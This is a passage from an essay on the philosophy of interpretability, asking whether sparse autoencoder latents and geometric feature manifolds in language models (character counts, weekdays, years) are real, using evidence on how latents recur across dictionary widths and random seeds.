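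Two interventions showed that the model uses this six-dimensional space. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect on predictions only when the next token was a line break. In a more precise test, Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt with 42 characters on its last line, subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model started a new line, even when they altered only the six dimensions.

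The discrete and continuous descriptions are therefore two accounts of the same representation, but the continuous one is simpler. To detect the end of a line, some of the model's attention heads (components that move information between tokens) rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Describing the same step with latents requires a long list of interactions between pairs of latents. Gurnee and colleagues call this added complexity a "complexity tax".

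Gurnee and colleagues compared three dictionaries of different sizes and found that the latents had very similar ranges in all three. If wider dictionaries sampled the curve more finely, the largest should have had more latents with narrower ranges. Some latents did split, but by a different property. Three covered about the same counts, but one fired at all line widths, another responded more to wide lines and the third responded more to positions near the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line acts as a fixed point from which the ranges develop.

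This is a mixed result for the fourth candidate. The curve persists, as expected, but the individual latents persist too, so the case gives no reason to think shapes are more stable than latents. It also shows that a manifold doesn't always lead to ever finer splitting.

### How much of the shape is real?

Readers can infer more from a drawing of a curve than the evidence supports. Modell and colleagues define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them, and they distinguish two claims about how a network represents it. The weaker claim is that values correspond one-to-one and continuously to directions in the network, so a cycle of values gives a loop and a range of values gives a curve with two ends. The stronger claim is that distances match too, so equal steps in value are equal steps along the curve.

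Modell and colleagues tested both on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 Small, using an SAE to extract the relevant part of each activation. The years lie along a curve in almost perfect order (a rank correlation above 0.99), but recent years are further apart. The distances fit well (a correlation of 0.99) if each year's position is the logarithm of the number of years between it and 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. On this scale, 1998 and 1999 are almost six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. The evidence for this scale is weaker than the evidence for the order, because Modell and colleagues tried it after even spacing had failed. It needs a new test, perhaps on a model with a later release date.

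The weekday circle is less continuous than it looked. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged the activations for each day in three language models and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then moved activations along this curve in equal steps at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's output changed slowly near each weekday and rapidly in between, as one would expect if the model had seven separate weekday states.

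They also tested whether the points between the days might represent time of day. Late hours did shift the activation towards the next day, but by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to those from late hours. Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the model's predicted hour by only about a minute. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle, based on the difference between late and early prompts, changed it by one to two hours.

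When a prompt expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed close to the line for one of the two days, so the gaps between days remained unfilled. In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday were widely scattered, but much of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, seven clusters remained.

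Bhalla and colleagues had reported smoother behaviour. When they moved activations from Wednesday towards Thursday at a middle layer, the probabilities of the two answers changed gradually. Gupta and colleagues found that steering close to the output gives smoother changes than steering early, probably because few layers are left to amplify small differences. A smooth change in the output therefore doesn't show that the intermediate activations represent anything.

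Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the words for the weekdays explain part of the step-like pattern, but not all of it. Weekdays are also discrete, so temperature or colour might behave differently. Still, a realist should probably treat the seven states and their cyclic order as real, but not the arcs between the days. If so, a wider SAE should stop dividing the circle once each day has its own latent, and any further splitting should follow context, such as whether the text is a news report or a list of opening hours.

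### Shapes and the test across widths

A shape meets the inferability condition only if a fixed rule can find the latents that cover it. Matching decoder directions by cosine similarity works for some families but is a poor rule here. With four latents on a circle, neighbours are perpendicular and opposite latents have a similarity of −1, so grouping similar directions wouldn't find the family. Bhalla and colleagues compared five rules on latents for colours, weekdays and temperatures, and decoder similarity failed to separate the three groups.

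Rules based on which latents fire together worked better. One uses the Ising model from physics to estimate how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or separately, controlling for how often each fires and for the influence of the other latents. Latents for different parts of a shape may rarely fire together, and this tendency to fire separately is itself a sign that they belong to the same family. The method recovered shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. But Bhalla and colleagues ran this search on a single SAE with 32,768 latents, so it is not yet known whether the rule finds the same shapes at other widths.

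Agreement is easy in the ideal case. Joining 12 evenly spaced points on a unit circle with straight lines gives a polygon that is never more than 0.034 from the circle. With 24 points the largest gap is 0.009, so the two polygons differ by less than 5 percent of the radius. For real networks, Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs and found that their decoder directions matched only weakly. Latent activations also matched weakly on random text, but strongly on inputs from a particular manifold. This is the closest published result to the claim that shapes survive when individual latents do not, though the SAEs differed in more than width.

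Some of that agreement is expected, because accurate reconstructions necessarily resemble each other. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained did less well at keeping each shape in a small group of latents, which accurate reconstruction doesn't require. They needed considerably more latents to reconstruct a shape than it had dimensions, and many of those latents overlapped or also responded to other things.

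The method used to draw the shape can also add to it. A smooth closed curve can be drawn through any seven points, so its smoothness is not evidence of continuity. Two-dimensional plots can also hide structure, and Modell and colleagues found that the weekday and month circles look quite distorted in three dimensions. The order of the weekdays, by contrast, could easily have been different, since seven points have 360 possible orders around a loop, ignoring direction and starting point. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that the shortest loop through the weekday averages follows the calendar, which meets the non-triviality condition, at least as far as chance is concerned.

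The character count does best on the projection condition. Many counts that the model encounters fall between the peaks of the ten latents. The curve predicts where the activations for those counts should be, and substituting the average activations for different counts changes the model's behaviour. After finding one attention head that rotates the curve, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would need other heads to produce the curvature. The weekday circle meets the projection condition for the days themselves but not for values between them.

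It is unclear how many families are like the character count, because researchers have mostly studied properties already known to be continuous or cyclic, such as age and colour. Michaud and colleagues looked for crowded manifolds in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B by measuring how similar each decoder direction was to its nearest neighbour. Few latents had a nearly identical neighbour, and in the SAE where they checked those latents, the neighbours never fired. This is evidence against very fine sampling but not against manifolds in general, because neighbours evenly spaced on a circle have a similarity of 0.97 with 24 latents, but only 0.87 with 12 and 0.5 with 6. Many other families are probably not continuous. For example, there is no obvious halfway point between a base64 latent for letters and one for digits.

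### Is this structural realism?

Structural realism is the view that science gives us knowledge of the relations between things but not of what the things are in themselves. The philosopher John Worrall revived it in 1989, using Fresnel's theory of light as his main example. Fresnel was wrong about the ether, the medium he thought light travelled in, but his equations for reflection and refraction survived in later physics. Realism about manifolds looks similar, since the latents can change with the autoencoder's width while the arrangement they form stays the same.

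The mathematician Max Newman raised a classic objection to this kind of view in a 1928 critique of Bertrand Russell. Claiming only that certain things stand in relations with a certain structure says almost nothing, because any collection with enough members can be arranged to fit that structure. For example, any seven activations form a cycle if one may choose the relation freely. A realist about the weekday circle can avoid this objection by specifying the relation, such as the distance between average activations, but the claim is then no longer purely structural.

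Structural realism also fits networks badly because their activations are observable. In Worrall's example, we know the equations but can't observe the medium they describe. In a network, researchers can read every coordinate of the activation for "Tuesday" and say which inputs produce it, so the points on the circle are no more hidden than the relations between them. Researchers don't know which of the countless relations among activations the network uses. Realism about shapes is structural only in that it treats the arrangement as real without favouring any one set of latents that covers it. It doesn't require the stronger view that only relations exist.

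Massimi's definition lets the realist restate the claim in terms of an event. As a line fills up, the activation moves along a curve in activation space, and a line break becomes more probable near the end. The curve by itself isn't an event, so it can't be a phenomenon. The event is stable because the prediction depends on position, and Gurnee and colleagues tested this dependency by substituting one count for another. The requirement that a phenomenon be a stable event also explains why the arcs between weekdays don't qualify, even though they belong to the fitted curve as much as the weekdays do.

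## What realism remains about individual features

Interpretability researchers mostly report findings about single latents, such as that one detects Arabic or that another promotes words about hair. Some single latents survive a change of width. But if what survives is instead an event, such as an activation moving along a curve as a line of text fills up, it is unclear what these reports are about. A realist therefore needs to know how many single latents survive before deciding what to say about them.

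### Latents that persist across widths

Leask and colleagues found a pair of latents with a cosine similarity of 0.99, one from an SAE with 768 latents and the other from an SAE with 1,536, and other pairs are also very similar. For every latent in the wider SAE, they plotted its highest similarity to any latent in the narrower one, and the plot contains a cluster of these close matches.

A formula from Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, shows how similar two latents must be to add nearly the same thing to a layer. The squared difference between their contributions, divided by the squared size of the first, is

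$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the firing records, and $r$ is the ratio of the latents' overall firing strengths. Li treats a value of up to 0.25 as close enough. The value is at least $1 - c^2\rho^2$ whatever $r$ is, so $c\rho$ has to be at least 0.87 for a pair to qualify. Two latents with a decoder similarity of 0.7, a common threshold for a match, therefore never qualify, even if they always fire together. The 0.99 pair qualifies if the two latents fire equally strongly overall and $\rho$ is at least 0.88. The pair probably meets these conditions, but this isn't certain because Leask and colleagues' example shows only the inputs on which each latent fires most strongly.

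Latents also often persist over larger changes of width. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* measures the share of latents in a dictionary that have a match in every larger dictionary. In one group of SAEs, this share was 59 percent for the dictionary with 512 latents, 73 percent for 4,096 and 48 percent for 32,768.

The same study also compared dictionaries of equal width that started from different random seeds. At three widths, 92, 87 and 54 percent of latents had a match. At the largest width, changing only the seed leaves almost as many latents unmatched as moving to larger dictionaries does. Some of the apparent effect of width is probably an effect of the seed, although the two comparisons use slightly different matching rules.

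### Recurrence across random seeds

Two SAEs can contain the same latents in a different order, so researchers have to match the latents before counting how many recur. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) lists the changes that leave an SAE's output exactly the same: reordering the latents, or increasing a latent's values and shortening its decoder direction to compensate. Latents that fire together may also allow other changes, because a different set of directions can sometimes produce almost the same output.

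Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the latents one-to-one, first by decoder direction and then by encoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of latents were shared. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents are easy to describe, including one that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

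The largest study, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, it estimated the probability of reappearing in another:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j \cos\!\big(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}^{(k)}_j\big) \ge 0.7\right]$$

The sum counts the other SAEs that contain at least one latent with a similar enough direction. The average was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. Many reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears at least 95 percent of the time. The stable share was 52 percent in their comparison of SAE designs and 45 percent in their comparison of networks and layers, although both comparisons include this layer and width.

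They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable latents fell sharply. Recurrence in the trained network therefore isn't just a by-product of how SAEs learn, although an easily described latent can be just such a by-product.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tries to make latents recur more often by penalizing large weights. In a separate study of networks that process images, Li tested whether matching latents do the same thing by ablating a latent and, separately, its match from another seed. The pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects on the network's output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first effect.

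| Study | Network and width | What counts as recurring | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, 3,072 | Decoder similarity of at least 0.7 to any latent | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Decoder similarity of at least 0.7 to any latent | 75% on average |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7 | 42% |
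| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7 | 30% |
| *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders* | Pythia 70M, 16,384 | Paulo and Belrose's rule, across three seeds | Under 2%, or about 35% of live latents with the penalty |
| Li | Two image networks, 3,072 or 6,144 | Ablating the match has nearly the same effect | 12% to 70% |

One-to-one matching makes little difference to these figures. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same result when they took each latent's closest counterpart instead, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. Requiring the encoders to agree as well is a stricter test, and probably accounts for part of the gap between 75 and 42 percent.

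The type of SAE matters more. Leask and colleagues' SAEs used an L1 penalty, while most of the other SAEs were TopK. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two types with about the same number of latents active on each token, 81 percent of latents were stable with the L1 penalty and 52 percent with TopK. However, the L1 SAE explained less of the variance (83 percent, compared with 89 percent for TopK).

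Width also affects stability, though not always in the same direction. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, quadrupling the width lowered the share of stable features from 68 to 51 percent in one layer of Gemma 2 2B but raised it from 34 to 39 percent in an early layer of GPT-2.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should prioritize consistency, and report that TopK SAEs reach a consistency of 0.80 on Pythia 160M. This is the average similarity of matched pairs of latents, not the share of latents that recur. Every pair could have a similarity of 0.8, or three quarters could be identical and the rest have a similarity of 0.2. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest average. Unlike the other studies, they found TopK SAEs more consistent than SAEs with an L1 penalty.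 One reason may be that their average includes every latent, and the L1 SAE had many that rarely fired and matched poorly.

The weight penalty raised the proportion of shared latents from under 2 to about 35 percent, but this improvement is also smaller than it looks. At the sparsity level tested most closely, the penalty left only about 1,700 of 16,384 latents alive, so the number of shared latents rose from at most 330 to roughly 600.

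Li's results show that pairs with matching directions can still fail the ablation test. In one setting, 512 of 2,560 pairs had encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7, but 208 of those failed. Up to 70 percent of all pairs passed in another setting, so the test isn't impossibly strict. No pair passed when Li replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions stayed random. Width also had a large effect. For the same layer of the same network, 41 percent of pairs passed with 6,144 latents and 70 percent with 3,072.

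### Four answers

A realist has at least four ways to interpret this mixture of latents that recur and latents that don't.

The most austere position is that only phenomena are real, not single latents. A latent is then part of the apparatus, like the liquid argon in the ATLAS detector. The argon helps physicists infer that a Higgs boson has decayed, but it doesn't correspond to any part of the boson. This position explains how findings about a network could be stable when latents are not. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, reports an average similarity of only about 0.35 between matched latents from different SAE seeds, but its measure of the localization of causal effects was stable across retrained copies of the studied network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, suggests that broad clusters of latents may be more consistent across seeds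 than single latents.

A second answer is that reality comes in degrees, and a latent is more real the more it persists across widths and seeds. Degrees of reality here are best understood as the extent to which the network determines a latent's identity, since it sounds odd to say that something half exists. The training run contributed little to a latent that reappears in all 95 other SAEs, but if a latent reappears in only two, much of its identity came from the starting point. This view fits the data better than a simple yes or no, and researchers can measure $\hat{p}$.

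On the third answer, a latent is real because it belongs to something else that is real. Massimi's account of natural kinds provides a model. In a passage that Potochnik quotes, Massimi defines them as "historically identified and open-ended groupings of modally robust phenomena". Each phenomenon must display lawlike dependencies, and the grouping must support reliable inferences about what would happen under various conditions. The lawlike dependencies replace the essential properties a more traditional realist might use to define a kind. The electron, for example, would be real as a grouping that includes the bending of cathode rays and the electrolysis of water, and scientists could add more phenomena later. A base64 feature could similarly group the network's response to base64 letters, its response to base64 digits and the resulting changes in its predictions. A latent would be real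 as part of this grouping, and a wider dictionary could add members without starting a new kind.

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) suggests a looser version. Dennett held that a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing the data item by item. He illustrated this with the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules. Some arrangements of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, and one can predict where a glider will be without working out the state of every cell. Gliders are real patterns by this standard, even though the rules apply only to cells. Two people can find different patterns in the same data, with different amounts of error, and both patterns can be real. A latent could be real in this sense if using it shortens the description of the network's activity.

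Potochnik offers a fourth answer as an option for pluralists, without fully endorsing it. She accepts Massimi's modally robust phenomena but doubts that science groups them into unitary kinds. Different classifications may cut across each other because they serve different purposes, and scientists may have no reason to reconcile them. We would then know patterns that many phenomena share in some respects but not others, without knowing any sets of phenomena that fully belong together. Potochnik regards it as an empirical question how often classifications single out unitary kinds. On this view, many overlapping SAE dictionaries could describe real patterns, with no fact about which one groups the network's activity correctly.

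### The answers applied to four cases

The four examples test the answers in different ways, because the 0.99 pair persists, the base64 latents split, the "Einstein" latent breaks down into parts, and the "make sure" latent has no counterpart in a narrower dictionary.

| Case | Only phenomena are real | Reality comes in degrees | Real as part of a kind or pattern | Cross-cutting patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
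| 0.99 pair | The shared response is real, and both latents detect it | High across these two widths, unknown elsewhere | Both latents are real and belong to one grouping | One real pattern, found twice |
| Base64 | The response to base64 is real, but the latents are not | The broad latent scores well among narrow dictionaries, its successors among wider ones | The broad latent and its successors all belong to one grouping | The broad and fine patterns are real, and base64 digits may also belong with other digits |
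| "Einstein" | The latent isn't real, but an effect specific to Einstein might be | Unknown, but low if only wide dictionaries contain it | Real if it supports predictions that its parts don't | Patterns for scientists, Germans and words in E overlap, and none is the correct grouping |
| "Make sure" | The class of inputs may be real, but the latent isn't | Zero at 768 latents, and the total depends on the widths sampled | Real if it supports predictions about the output | A real pattern that matters for some purposes |

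The answers differ least on the 0.99 pair. Everyone accepts that the two latents respond to the same thing, and whether to call that thing a feature is partly a matter of wording.

An experiment could help to settle the disagreement over the "Einstein" latent. Researchers could ablate the latent and compare the result with ablating only its contributions along the directions for scientists, famous people, Germans and so on. If the latent has a further effect, such as making "relativity" more probable, that is evidence for a distinct Einstein pattern. If it has none, there is no reason under the third answer to count Einstein as a separate pattern. The fourth answer is compatible with either result, which makes it easier to defend but less informative.

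The second and third answers differ on "make sure". On the graded view, the pattern's absence from the dictionary with 768 latents counts against its being real, but on the derivative view that absence is a fact about the narrow dictionary and has no bearing on whether the pattern is real.

### Does persistence measure reality?

One worry about the graded view is that it favors latents just because they fire often. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents fired on 0.44 percent of tokens on average, while unstable ones (those that reappear at most 5 percent of the time) fired on 0.18 percent.

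But frequency isn't the whole explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable latents from the reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. By the averages above, the unstable group would have fired more often in total (4 × 0.18 = 0.72). Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and the network's predictions. Stable latents sometimes fire more strongly, which may explain some of the difference. Stable latents also don't seem to be the most superficial ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11 percent for stable latents, which more often responded to phrases and grammatical constructions.

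An experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues raises a harder problem. They built artificial activations from 100 known features, 80 pointing in varied directions and 20 lying in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 from nearly every seed, but latents in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the SAEs found the right plane but divided it differently each time. All 100 features were equally real by construction, so reproducibility across seeds measured how easily an SAE could recover a feature.

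Something similar may happen in real networks. The unstable latents from GPT-2 occupied a space with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones did, and the space found with one seed closely approximated the spaces found with others. A graded realist could sensibly say that the space is real to a high degree and the latents in it to a low degree, but would then no longer be grading each latent separately.

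The score also depends on which dictionaries a researcher trains. If the "make sure" latent is missing at 768 latents but present at the seven larger widths that Leask and colleagues used, its score is 7/8, or 0.88. Training two more SAEs with 192 and 384 latents, neither of which contains it, would lower the score to 0.7, although the network hasn't changed. Reporting all the widths and seeds at which a latent appears would be better. Persistence is useful evidence about a latent, especially when the latent is compared with others of similar frequency, but it isn't a degree of reality.

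### Does the derivative view make too much real?

Dennett's standard is easy to meet. Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 tokens in a text of a million. Identifying one position takes about 20 bits, so listing all 1,000 takes about 20,000 bits. If the rule "fires on base64" is right except at 50 positions, listing the exceptions takes about 1,000 bits and stating the rule takes perhaps a few hundred more. For someone who already has the text, the rule saves more than 18,000 bits, so the pattern is real by that standard.

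A short description of when a latent fires is not enough to make it a feature of the network. Heap and colleagues found a latent that fires on the fragment "lat" in a network with random weights. That latent's firing can also be described briefly, but its pattern comes mostly from the text.

Massimi's conditions are more demanding because they require lawlike dependencies and successful inferences. For a latent, a reasonable minimum is the projection condition, for both inputs and interventions. A further requirement could be that ablating a matching latent from another dictionary has the same effect. This would exclude many latents. In Li's three settings, only 50, 211 and 368 of the 640 latents sampled in each passed the ablation test with their matches in all four other SAEs. So a derivative view with these requirements doesn't count too many latents as real, though Li's test compares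 SAEs trained with different seeds, not different widths.

Another worry is that researchers decide what to group together. They could keep a grouping called "base64 feature" indefinitely by adding whatever the next dictionary contains. Massimi allows membership to change over time, but as Potochnik notes, she also distinguishes kinds that evolve from kinds that turn out to be empty. A grouping should therefore be able to fail. If the letters latent and the digits latent supported no shared predictions, researchers should conclude that there was never one base64 feature, even if the label was convenient.

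### What could "deception feature" name?

The first answer makes it hard to explain what ordinary labels refer to. Researchers might call a latent a deception feature because it fires on stories about lying. If no single latent is real, that label seems to name nothing in the network.

A defender of the first answer can say that the label names a phenomenon instead. For example, when the network processes a request to mislead someone, its activations shift in a certain way and false statements become more probable. This claim is better than the original label because it specifies the inputs and the effect. It also shows that the label is ambiguous. A latent that fires on stories about lying need not be active when the network itself lies, and Arad and colleagues found that latents rarely both respond to a word and promote it. The label might therefore cover two phenomena, or only a class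 of texts, with no effect on honesty.

So on the first answer, the label can still refer to something, provided that researchers find it. This answer is weakest for very stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about half the latents in a dictionary recur in nearly all the others. If researchers can also predict such a latent's inputs and effects, the phenomenon corresponds to it one-to-one, and denying that the latent itself is real adds little.

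It is also uncertain whether groups of latents do better where single latents fail. Li tried to reproduce each latent's effect with latents from the other SAE, using either a group of up to eight or a weighted sum of all of them. In each setting, the weighted sum succeeded for at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of poorly matched latents. This doesn't refute realism about families, because Li tested whether a group could replace one latent, not whether one family could replace another. But it means a defender of the first answer can't assume that every unstable latent is a fragment of something stable.

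The third answer, with its stricter requirements, handles these cases best. Under it, researchers can call a latent a "deception feature" if it takes part in phenomena they have tested, and until then the label is a hypothesis. We should also keep the fourth answer's idea that groupings depend on purpose. "Einstein" belongs with scientists for one purpose and with Germans for another, and Massimi's account of phenomena doesn't require one of these groupings to be the correct one.

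### The conventional realist's reply

A conventional realist can still hold that a network has a finite set of true features and that SAEs only approximate it. Song and colleagues support this view with a theorem. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $k$ features, and that no two different sums give the same activation. With enough suitable data, any two dictionaries of the right size that satisfy these conditions and reconstruct the activations perfectly must then be identical, apart from order and scale. On artificial data made from known features, TopK SAEs of the right width matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.97. In another experiment, SAEs with twice as many latents as there were true features matched the true features at 0.95 but each other at only 0.77, so dictionaries can disagree even when there is a single true set. However, the theorem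 assumes that such a set exists, so it can't show that real activations are sums of this kind, and nobody knows the right width for a real network.
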